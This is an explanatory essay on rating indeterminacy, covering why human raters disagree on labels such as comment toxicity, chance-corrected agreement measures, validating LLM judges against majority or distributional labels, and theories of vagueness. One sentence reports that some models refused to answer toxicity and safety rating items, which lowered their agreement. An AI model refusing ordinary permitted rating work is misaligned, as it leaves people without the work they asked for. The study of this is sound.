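# Rating indeterminacy: should an LLM judge follow the majority of human raters or rate independently?

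## Rating tasks and the assumption of one correct label

A rating task consists of a set of items, an instruction or rubric, and a fixed list of possible ratings. The items can be comments on a news site, summaries of an article or answers from a chatbot. A rater picks the rating that fits each item under the instruction. AI developers depend on these ratings to train and evaluate models. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this rating. An LLM that rates items in place of a person is called an LLM judge.

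Most rating tasks rest on the assumption that each item has one correct rating, but for many items more than one rating is reasonable under the instruction. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition rating indeterminacy. Human raters then disagree, and whoever sets up an LLM judge has to decide whether it should match the majority's rating, match the distribution of human ratings, or apply the rubric independently.

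Toxicity in online comments is a common example. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced 1.8 million forum comments, now known as Civil Comments, which crowd workers had rated as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The instructions defined a toxic comment as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". About 8% of the comments were labelled toxic. The paper's measurements assume that the labels are reliable, and Borkan and colleagues warned that this is a significant assumption that does not hold in every use.

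In the competition version of Civil Comments, Jigsaw, a unit of Alphabet, gave each comment a toxicity value between 0 and 1 and counted values of 0.5 or higher as toxic. Most comments in the collection had between 3 and 10 raters, and a few had thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Suppose 20 people rate a comment as either "toxic" or "not toxic", and 12 choose "toxic". Twelve out of 20 is 0.6, so the comment counts as toxic, just as it would if all 20 had chosen "toxic".

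### Why several people rate each item

One person's rating is a noisy measurement. Raters get tired, misread a line or happen to be strict, and the next person makes different slips. *PainterBench*, a benchmark for models that draw, has a good illustration. *PainterBench* (2026) takes its standard from an earlier collection in which 50 people rated 11,075 drawings, with a median of eight ratings per drawing. Two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39. Averages are much steadier, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from the correlation r between two single ones:

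reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means, roughly, how strongly the average would correlate with the average from another group of the same size. With k = 8 and r = 0.39, it is 3.12 / 3.73, or 0.84. With five raters, it would be 0.76.

Voting works on the same principle. If each rater finds the right answer 70% of the time and the raters err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) found that adding workers improved the majority-vote label on closed tasks, which have a fixed list of answers. *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) describes an older result on recognizing emotion in text, where the combined ratings of four non-experts matched the quality of an expert's.

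All of this assumes that each item has one correct label. The comment with the 12-to-8 split may not have one. The eight raters in the minority may have made a mistake, or they may have a defensible reading of a loosely worded definition. More raters would measure the split more precisely, but even a split of 1,200 to 800 would not show which explanation is right.

The next step is to combine several people's ratings of each item into one rating, called a pooled label. For unordered categories, the usual rule is to take the majority label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), for instance, uses the label that at least two of three human coders chose. Ordered scales allow other rules. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) takes the median of three annotators' ratings of the stance in a text, and *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) takes the mean of three ratings on a scale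 from 1 to 5. The choice of rule can change the label. If five people rate a summary 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the most common rating is 1, the median is 2 and the mean is 2.6.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that it is common to collect three to five responses per item and merge them before publishing the data. They object that merging erases disagreement by treating it as noise. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) describe a "single truth" paradigm and conclude that reliable comparisons of models often need more than ten raters per item. But they found that when the goal is only to measure how often a model matches the majority, money is generally better spent on more items than on more raters.

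### Inter-rater agreement

A pooled label doesn't show how much the raters agreed, so researchers usually report agreement separately. For two raters, the simplest measure is the share of items to which both give the same rating. For a larger group, researchers can use the share of all pairs of raters who agree, a method that Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), trace to the statistician Joseph Fleiss. Twenty raters make 190 pairs. For the running example comment, 66 pairs agree on "toxic" and 28 agree on "not toxic", for a total of 94 pairs, or 49%, so two raters drawn at random are slightly more likely to disagree than to agree.

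Raw agreement misleads when one rating is rare. If two raters each called a random 8% of comments toxic without reading any of them, they would still agree on about 85%. In a starker example from Artstein, annotators search biology text for passages about the renaming of genes, and only about 200 of more than 19,000 words and symbols qualify. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98% of the text does not qualify.

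The remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. The general form is

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement that the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Artstein and Poesio work through a small example with 100 items, which carries over directly to comments:

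| | Rater A: toxic | Rater A: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: toxic | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: not toxic | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 comments, so observed agreement is 0.70. Rater A calls 30% of the comments toxic and Rater B calls 40% toxic. If their labels were statistically independent, both would say "toxic" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of comments and "not toxic" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so expected agreement is 0.54. Cohen's kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the raters achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' frequencies instead and gives 0.34 for the same table.

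Kappa in this form requires two raters and a complete table. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes a more general coefficient based on disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5 and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as unordered categories, so that 1 and 2 disagree as much as 1 and 4. It rises to 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as equally spaced, because most of the disagreements are between neighboring values.

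Agreement among human raters varies widely from task to task. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha for the human raters of 20 datasets. It was 0.88 for naming the object in a small photograph, 0.60 for the quality of summaries, 0.20 for the safety of chatbot conversations and about 0.01 for preferences between synthetic voices.

A low agreement figure is harder to interpret. Artstein and Poesio argue that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. This reasoning leaves little room for items that two careful people can reasonably rate differently. They also warn against trusting high agreement too much, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

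### LLM judges and their validation

An LLM judge receives the same item, instruction and list of permitted ratings as a human rater, and returns a rating. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets. Wherever possible, they used the original instruction to the human raters as the prompt, plus the list of allowed answers and a request not to explain. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels reached a kappa of 0.84 on one test of instruction following, but fell below zero on the safety of chatbot conversations. Toxicity and safety were among the properties with the lowest agreement, partly because some models refused to answer.

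Those models are now old, but safety ratings remain difficult. Omar and colleagues took panels of three human raters and replaced one rating on each panel with a model's. On one set of safety conversations, the swap lowered agreement, measured by alpha, for 10 of 11 models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, alpha fell from 0.20 to 0.14.

Researchers normally validate an LLM judge before relying on it. In the standard procedure, as Guerdan and colleagues describe it, an evaluator collects several human ratings for each item in a validation set, combines them into a single "gold" label, has the judge rate the same items, and computes how often the judge agrees with the label. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) is a typical case. It uses an LLM to grade answers for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user when it should not. Three people labeled 299 answers, and the majority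 label served as the reference. The grader caught all 131 answers that the majority had marked as sycophantic, and its only errors were marking some that the majority had not. However, the three people had discussed the cases they disagreed on before settling on final labels, so those labels showed less disagreement than independent ratings would have.

Some researchers use the human majority as a reference without assuming it is always correct. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the US Federal Reserve, compares the majority vote of three LLMs with that of human raters and finds that they match on 81% of articles. It treats the human majority as the best available proxy for the true classification, and explicitly not as ground truth.

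Pooling raters' labels also makes a judge look better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the models' average alpha rose by 0.08 when they were compared with the majority of the coders instead of individual coders, although the texts and the models' answers stayed the same. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a much wider gap on whether long transcripts contain fabricated values. Its judge agreed with the majority of four experts at a kappa of 0.71, while the experts agreed with one another at only 0.40. This doesn't show that the judge is a better rater than the experts, because a majority vote cancels much of each person's idiosyncrasy, and an expert compared with such a vote would probably have scored above 0.40 too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in models, makes a fairer comparison by testing its judge against individual people. The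 judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.71, and they agreed with one another at 0.76.

People can't score perfectly against a pooled label either. Omar and colleagues point out that individual annotators also disagree with the majority, so nobody can tell whether a judge's score is good without knowing the highest score people can reach on the task. On the running comment, standard validation would mark 8 of the 20 people wrong.

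### Where the choice of label changes a decision

Content filtering is the clearest case. In Guerdan and colleagues' model, the operator suppresses an item once support for "toxic" reaches a set threshold. If support means the share of raters, a 50% threshold would remove the example comment, which 12 of 20 raters called toxic, but a 75% threshold would not. A site for children might choose 25%. An operator who has only the majority label cannot make that choice, because a comment with a 12-to-8 split gets the same label as one that every rater called toxic.

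In model evaluation, how replies are labeled affects the reported result. In red-teaming, safety testers attack a model with hostile prompts and report the share of replies that are toxic. In an extreme case, 12 of 20 raters call each of 100 replies toxic. The toxicity rate is then 100% by majority label, but the average share of "toxic" votes is 60%. An LLM judge that reads the definition narrowly and agrees with the other eight raters every time would report 0%.

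LLM judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and adjusts toward those that earn more reward. In *RAR^2* (2026), the reward comes from an LLM judge's verdicts on the points of a rubric. Because a single verdict doesn't show how reliable it is, the method collects several on each point. Performance improved up to five verdicts per point, but going from five to seven required 40% more judge calls and changed performance by at most 0.54%. This repetition measures whether the judge is consistent with itself. A judge could call the example comment "toxic" five times out of five, and the model in training would learn to avoid such comments, although 8 out of 20 people saw nothing wrong with it.

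Two judges could rate that comment differently. One estimates what most people would say and answers "toxic". The other applies the definition, decides that the comment is blunt but wouldn't make anyone leave a conversation, and answers "not toxic". Standard validation counts the first answer as correct and the second as an error, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Should a judge give the answer most people would give, or the one it reaches from the rubric?

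## Why raters disagree: vagueness, ambiguity, different standards and error

Whether the judge should follow the eight raters who said "not toxic" depends partly on why they said it. Raters disagree mainly because the concept is vague, the item is ambiguous, they hold different standards, or someone made an error. An evaluator can test for each cause by changing part of the task and asking again.

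### Four sources and their tests

An item or instruction is ambiguous when it has several distinct readings and the context does not settle which one applies. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. Adding context tests whether the item is ambiguous. If raters also see a preceding sentence about a football game, most of the disagreement should disappear.

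A concept is vague when it has borderline cases because nothing fixes where the line falls. Raters may all understand "rude" in the same way and still not know how rude a remark must be to count as toxic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity using the word "child", which can mean either someone's offspring or a young person. A speaker can clear up that ambiguity by saying which sense she meant. But she can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under 18" just by intending it, because ordinary usage contains no such limit, so she would have to stipulate one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) applies the same distinction to the rubrics of LLM judges, where defining a term removes ambiguity but can leave its boundary fuzzy. The test for vagueness is therefore to stipulate a cut-off and see whether the raters converge.

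Error covers slips such as misreading a word or clicking the wrong button. Asking the same person again once they have forgotten their first answer tests for these slips, since a random slip is unlikely to happen twice.

Raters can also hold different standards. One person thinks blunt criticism is a normal part of debate, and another thinks it drives people away. More context won't change their minds, and they will answer the same way next month. If told to use a particular cut-off, they may apply it even if they disagree with it, so the evaluator also has to ask whether they think it is in the right place. People with a different standard will object strongly, while those who found the comment borderline usually won't.

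| Source | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Add context | Ratings converge |
| Vagueness | Stipulate a cut-off | Ratings converge, and raters accept the cut-off |
| Error | Ask the same rater again | The rater's answer changes |
| Different standards | All of the above | Raters keep their own view, even if they apply the cut-off |

Vagueness and different standards can be hard to tell apart. A vague word lets people set its threshold in different places, and they may come to regard their own as the right one (Égré 2026, *Vagueness*).

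When groups of raters disagree, it can also be hard to tell different standards from error. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some disagreement on 85% of comments and listed personal experience of harassment among the influences on ratings, which looks like a difference of standards. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite evidence that non-Black raters are more likely to call African American English toxic. Some of those raters may have a stricter standard, and others may misunderstand the dialect.

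### Asking the same rater twice

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, applied the test for error to Civil Comments, which contains about 100,000 repeat ratings of a comment by the same person. They assume that each rater has a "primary" label, the one that person would choose most often over many attempts, and they estimate the probability p that any single rating departs from it. With two possible ratings, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a departure:

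self-disagreement rate = 2 × p × (1 − p)

On comments with about the same split as the running example, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18. For a comment that 6 of 10 raters call toxic, Gordon and colleagues estimate that 54% of the ratings are primary "toxic" labels, 28% are primary "not toxic" labels and 18% are departures. Without the departures, the split is about 66% to 34%, or roughly 13 to 7 among 20 raters instead of 12 to 8. Random error therefore explains about one of the eight "not toxic" votes, and the other seven raters still think the comment is not toxic.

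A classifier can score much lower against individual raters than against the majority label. Gordon and colleagues tested one that always picks the majority label, using ROC AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scores 1.0 against majority labels by definition, but it scored only 0.73 against the estimated primary labels of individual raters. A popular model from the Civil Comments competition dropped from 0.97 to 0.73. That model is now old, but its score dropped because the raters disagreed. On a standard image-recognition task, where people mostly agree, always picking the majority label was still 91% accurate against individual raters.

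However, asking raters the same question again can make honest hesitation look like error, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. Égré cites a 1978 experiment in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person sometimes answered differently on different occasions. Even careful people waver on borderline cases. A fact checker who changes a verdict on an article may have focused on a different part of it the second time, and might accept either verdict. Some of the 18% is probably hesitation of this kind.

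The test also misses mistakes that people make consistently. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied phrases like "began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. Crowd workers disagreed about what followed from such sentences, although usually only one label was correct. According to the paper, they disagreed because they had trouble imagining a scenario other than the first one that came to mind. Such a person would probably give the same wrong answer again, so a minority answer that stays stable is not always reasonable.

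### What context and discussion change

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Their raters marked a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range meant the rater was unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity, though it could equally come from vagueness. Ranges in different places meant the raters disagreed.

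Crowd workers rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 Wikipedia discussion comments for toxicity, with five people rating each item. New groups then rated the same items with either added context, which for a comment was the post it replied to, or extra guidelines written by workers who had discussed their disagreements in a chat room.

Context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% on the tenth of comments where raters had been least sure, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the tenth where raters had disagreed most. For word pairs, the corresponding reductions were 21.4% in uncertainty and 22.2% in disagreement. Each tenth contained only five of 50 items, and extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. But the guidelines produced no significant improvement on the items with the most uncertainty, and neither did context on those with the most disagreement, so chance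 is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The remedies did much less across the full set. Giving every comment its context raised disagreement by 3.5%, and the guidelines had no significant overall effect. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each of the most uncertain items the remedy that matched its problem, average uncertainty and disagreement fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. One reason may be that the new guidelines were themselves vague. For example, "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic" leaves raters to decide what counts as condescending.

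Context can even make people disagree more. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale for how likely one sentence made the other. After removing unreliable raters and unusable items, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If people make random errors around one correct answer, their ratings should form a single cluster. For each sentence pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single-cluster model and a model that allowed several clusters to most of the ratings, then tested both on ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. For instance, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Averaging the ratings of such a pair can give a value that hardly anyone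 chose.

In an exploratory follow-up, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the rise, but tiredness should scatter ratings rather than cluster them, and the measure of clustering also doubled between words and sentences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share a default reading of a single word and that a longer text gives them more to interpret. So if adding context brings ratings together, ambiguity was probably part of the problem, but ambiguity may still be present if it doesn't.

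The form of the question can also affect which items raters disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate 720 items, each a conversation with two possible chatbot responses. Two students rated each item. They scored each response from 1 to 5, and in a separate session they chose the better response and said how much better it was. Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, but the students mostly disagreed on different items in each. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical.

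Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their data may overstate this, because a large gap between just two raters can arise by chance, and such gaps rarely recur on the same item. The instructions also asked only about "quality", which was deliberately left undefined. Still, it is risky to call an item contentious without saying what question people were answering. They also tested small language models that are now well out of date, all from 2024 or earlier and with at most 8 billion parameters. Those models generally agreed with one another more than people did, and the items they disagreed on were almost never the ones people disagreed on.

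### The tests on two comments

Suppose the comment with the 12-to-8 split is a blunt reply in an argument about politics. By Gordon and colleagues' estimates, asking the same 20 people again would give a split of about 13 to 7. Suppose also that showing them the whole thread changes nothing, because they had all understood the reply. The evaluator then adds a cut-off: harsh criticism of an argument is not toxic unless it also insults the person. With that cut-off, 18 of the 20 say "not toxic".

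The raters have converged, so the comment was at least partly a borderline case, but they have converged on the answer that the majority originally rejected. If the evaluator had stipulated that open contempt for someone's argument is toxic, 18 might have said "toxic" instead. Suppose the evaluator asks whether the cut-off is in the right place, and 14 people say it seems fine while 6 say it lets too much through. In that case, most of the split came from vagueness and a smaller part from different standards.

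Two sources of disagreement can affect the same item, as with this comment from Chen and Zhang's discussion task: "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." On its own, it could be a joke between friends or a put-down of a newcomer. Suppose 20 raters split evenly. The evaluator then shows them the previous post, a polite question from a new user, and the split moves to 15 to 5 in favor of "toxic". The five who changed their minds had imagined a friendlier exchange, so ambiguity explains their original votes. The five who still say "not toxic" agree that the reply is condescending, but don't think it is bad enough to count. Only a cut-off for how condescending a toxic reply must be can settle that disagreement, and discussing the cut-off before everyone had seen the previous post would have wasted the raters' time.

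### Does a borderline comment have a correct label?

If someone softens a vicious comment one word at a time until it is friendly, no single change seems to make it stop being toxic, yet the last version clearly isn't toxic. This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory among the most popular responses to the paradox. They differ on the correct label for a comment in the middle of the series.

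Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that "toxic" has a sharp boundary but that nobody can know where it is. On this view, either the 12 raters or the 8 are right. Ordinary logic stays intact, since every comment is either toxic or not. Critics find it hard to believe that any fact about how people use the word could set an exact boundary, and Égré calls the view controversial for assuming that such a fact exists.

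Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making "toxic" precise. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. The borderline comment is toxic on some and not on others, so neither label is determinately correct. "It is toxic or it is not" is still true, because it holds wherever the line is drawn. The drawback is that "some single word makes the difference" is also true for the same reason, although there is no particular word of which this is true.

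Degree theorists say that "toxic" can be partly true of a comment, perhaps to degree 0.6, in which case "not toxic" is true to degree 0.4. Softening the comment word by word then lowers the degree a little each time, and no sharp boundary is needed. But in the most common version of the theory, two claims joined by "and" are together only as true as the less true one. "This comment is toxic and not toxic" would then be true to degree 0.4, though most people would call it simply false. The degree also differs from the share of raters who said "toxic", since all 20 raters might give that label to a comment that is only mildly toxic.

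On all three theories, a 12-to-8 vote about a borderline comment does not show that the eight are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger conclusion, that people who learn they are arguing over a true borderline case should stop believing either side. Raters could do that in Civil Comments by choosing "Hard to Say", but they can't in a task with only two ratings. Égré reports that in 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel similarly thought questions about whether words like "heap" apply were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

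Guerdan and colleagues turned a related idea into a scoring rule in their 2024 framework. For each item, they define a valid response set, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instruction. For the Cheesehead question, the set contains both "yes" and "no". A judge's answer counts as correct if it is in the set. This rule is more generous than supervaluationism, under which neither answer would be determinately correct. It is closer to the opposite view, subvaluationism, under which a statement is true if it holds on at least one acceptable way of making the words precise.

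In a simulation, Guerdan and colleagues found that scoring against a single label underestimates a model's true performance, and that the gap grows with the share of items that have several valid responses. Finding every valid response for each item would take a lot of work, so they propose calculating a range for the true score. Suppose a judge matches the single label on 80 of 100 items, and that this label is always valid. If the evaluator knows only that 30 of the items are indeterminate, all 20 misses could be among them, so the true score could be from 80% to 100%. If the evaluator knows which items are indeterminate and finds that they include only 8 of the misses, the range narrows to 80% to 88%.

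One proposal for finding the indeterminate items is to sort all items by how much raters agree and choose a threshold. But agreement also depends on error, and "borderline" is itself vague. A 10-to-10 split may look like a clear sign of indeterminacy, but it is less clear whether 15 to 5 or 17 to 3 should count, so the evaluator has to stipulate a cut-off here too.

### Faultless disagreement

One person says licorice is delicious, and another says it isn't. They seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, and it is puzzling because two contradictory claims can't normally both be right.

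One response is that somebody is at fault, because there are facts about what is delicious. That is hard to accept for licorice. A second response is that the two people don't contradict each other, because each only means "delicious to me". But then it would be odd for the second person to reply "No, it isn't", since they would not be denying anything the first person said. Relativists try to keep both the contradiction and the lack of fault by saying that the two people disagree about a single claim, which is true by one person's standard of taste and false by the other's.

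Raters can also disagree because words are vague. Égré says the meaning of vague words often leaves room for "permissible disagreement". For example, a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will differ on who counts as old, although both know what the word means.

Civil Comments defines a toxic comment as one that would make "someone" want to leave a conversation, without specifying who. If "someone" means the rater, two raters can give opposite ratings and both be right, because each is reporting their own reaction. If it means most users of the site, a survey could find the correct answer, and one group of raters is wrong. If it means a reasonable person, the raters are disagreeing about what standard to apply.

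In some of these disagreements, one side is mistaken. People who argue about hate speech usually think the other side is wrong, not that it has different tastes. Some raters also know more than others. For example, a member of a group may recognize a coded insult that outsiders miss, in which case the outsiders have made an error, even if they are sincere.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

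Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should decide in advance how to handle these differences. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a detailed survey. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs this kind of data. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one standard set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it, which is what a company needs to train a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets are neither, because their creators never chose between the two.

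What a disagreement means depends on the annotation method. In descriptive annotation, raters are expected to differ, so low agreement is not a sign of bad data, although it is hard to tell errors from real differences of opinion. In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the dataset's creator should fix the problem.

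To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition.

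| Group | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9% is about what a 17-to-3 split on every post would produce. With detailed guidelines, agreement was higher than a 19-to-1 split on every post would produce. The short definition did not improve agreement. Raters in the control group, who had only this definition, seem to have relied on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group. The one-sentence definition in Civil Comments is closer to what the control group received than to the detailed guidelines, so its raters probably relied on their own opinions too.

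The experiment partly supports the objection that strict guidelines only hide the choice between standards. Because the groups were random, the prescriptive group probably held as wide a range of opinions as the descriptive group. Its members agreed because they applied the same rules, and would presumably have disagreed if asked for their personal views. Two opposite cut-offs could produce equally high agreement on opposite labels, as in the example of the blunt political reply.

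High agreement also can't show that a rule is good. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline under which a comment is derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed list. Every item would then have exactly one correct answer, and raters would agree almost perfectly, but the results would be misleading if the list were bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general point by asking whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Someone who answers yes by defining "decapitate" as "remove a head" has changed the subject to something that only sounds like decapitation.

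A written guideline can make the choice of standard easier to see. If 20 raters each follow their own idea of toxicity, nobody can say which idea produced the majority label, whereas critics can read a guideline and object to it. Röttger and colleagues count this as one of the main benefits of the prescriptive method, in which raters follow a guideline. A site that removes comments also has to draw a line somewhere, and its users can reasonably expect every moderator to draw it in the same place.

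The objection is correct that the choice remains, but guidelines do not have to hide it. Guidelines move the choice from the raters to whoever writes the rules, and the public can criticize those rules only if it can read them. In 2021, 300 pages of Facebook's moderation guidelines became public only because a whistleblower shared them. But some of the choice still stays with the raters, since no guideline covers every case. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

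Published guidelines may still not explain a particular label. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record which guideline they used for each item. The paper found only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required them to. Without that record, someone who objects to a label can read all the rules and still not know which one the rater applied.

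## Recording disagreement between raters: one label, a distribution or separate perspectives

Better guidelines reduce disagreement but rarely remove it, so whoever builds a dataset has to decide how to record what is left. The comment that 12 of 20 people called toxic could appear in a dataset in four ways:

| Record | Entry for the comment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Toxic" | How many raters disagreed |
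| Soft label | 0.6 toxic, 0.4 not toxic | How many raters there were, and who chose what |
| Group labels | One label or share for each group of raters | Differences within each group |
| Individual labels | 20 ratings, each with an anonymous rater ID | Why each rater chose that rating |

A soft label gives the share of raters who chose each rating. It keeps the 12-to-8 split, so a site can still set its own threshold for removing comments. However, a 3-to-2 split would produce the same soft label, although five ratings are much weaker evidence than 20.

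Individual labels are the fullest record, because anyone who has them can compute the majority label, the soft label and, if the dataset lists each rater's group, the group labels. But they don't show whether a rater would have accepted either rating, because each rater had to pick one.

### Two comments with the same soft label

Imagine that 10 of the 20 raters are under 35 and the other 10 are older, and that they all rate two comments:

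| | "Toxic" votes, under 35 | "Toxic" votes, 35 and over | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Comment B | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | (0.6, 0.4) |

Comment A splits raters within both age groups, while comment B mainly divides younger raters from older ones. The two comments have identical soft labels and the same overall agreement, with 94 of the 190 possible pairs of raters agreeing on each. The difference appears when pairs from the same age group are counted separately, as 42 of those 90 pairs agree on comment A and 74 agree on comment B.

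If age were unrelated to the ratings, a division as sharp as the one on comment B would occur in only about one in 1,400 comments with this split. Someone who runs a site for older people could reasonably keep comment B, but they couldn't tell that from the soft label.

Such patterns are hard to detect when each item has few raters. Say three younger and two older people rate a comment, and three of the five call it toxic. Even if age made no difference, all three "toxic" votes would come from the younger raters one time in ten.

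Small panels also produce unreliable soft labels. If 60% of a large population would call a comment toxic, three raters drawn at random from it will be unanimous 28% of the time, and most of a panel of five will say "not toxic" 32% of the time. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* similarly says that there are often too few annotators to capture the full diversity of opinion.

The obvious remedy is to have more people rate each item. Keeping each rater's individual labels is a cheaper, partial remedy. If one person has rated 500 comments, those ratings show how strict that person generally is, even if only two other people rated each comment.

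### Measuring the distance between distributions

An evaluator who has soft labels can ask an LLM judge for a distribution too, and then measure how far it is from the human one. Let p be the share of raters who chose a rating and q the probability that the judge gives it. Three common measures are

cross-entropy = −Σ p × log₂ q

KL divergence from p to q = Σ p × log₂ (p / q)

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(p to m) + ½ × KL(q to m)

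where Σ adds up the terms for all possible ratings and m is the midpoint between the two distributions. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler, is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could have for that item.

Suppose the judge gives the example comment a 0.9 probability of being toxic. The KL divergence is 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = −0.351 + 0.800, or about 0.45. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, (0.75, 0.25). These are 0.078 for the human distribution and 0.105 for the judge's, so the average is about 0.09.

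The table compares this judge with two others. It also includes the Manhattan distance, which simply adds up the absolute differences.

| Judge's distribution | Cross-entropy | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.42 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | Infinite | Infinite | 0.24 | 0.8 |

Cross-entropy is awkward because even a perfect prediction scores 0.97 on this comment but would score 0 on a comment that everyone called toxic. Both cross-entropy and KL divergence also become infinite if the judge gives zero probability to a rating that even one person chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence is always between 0 and 1.

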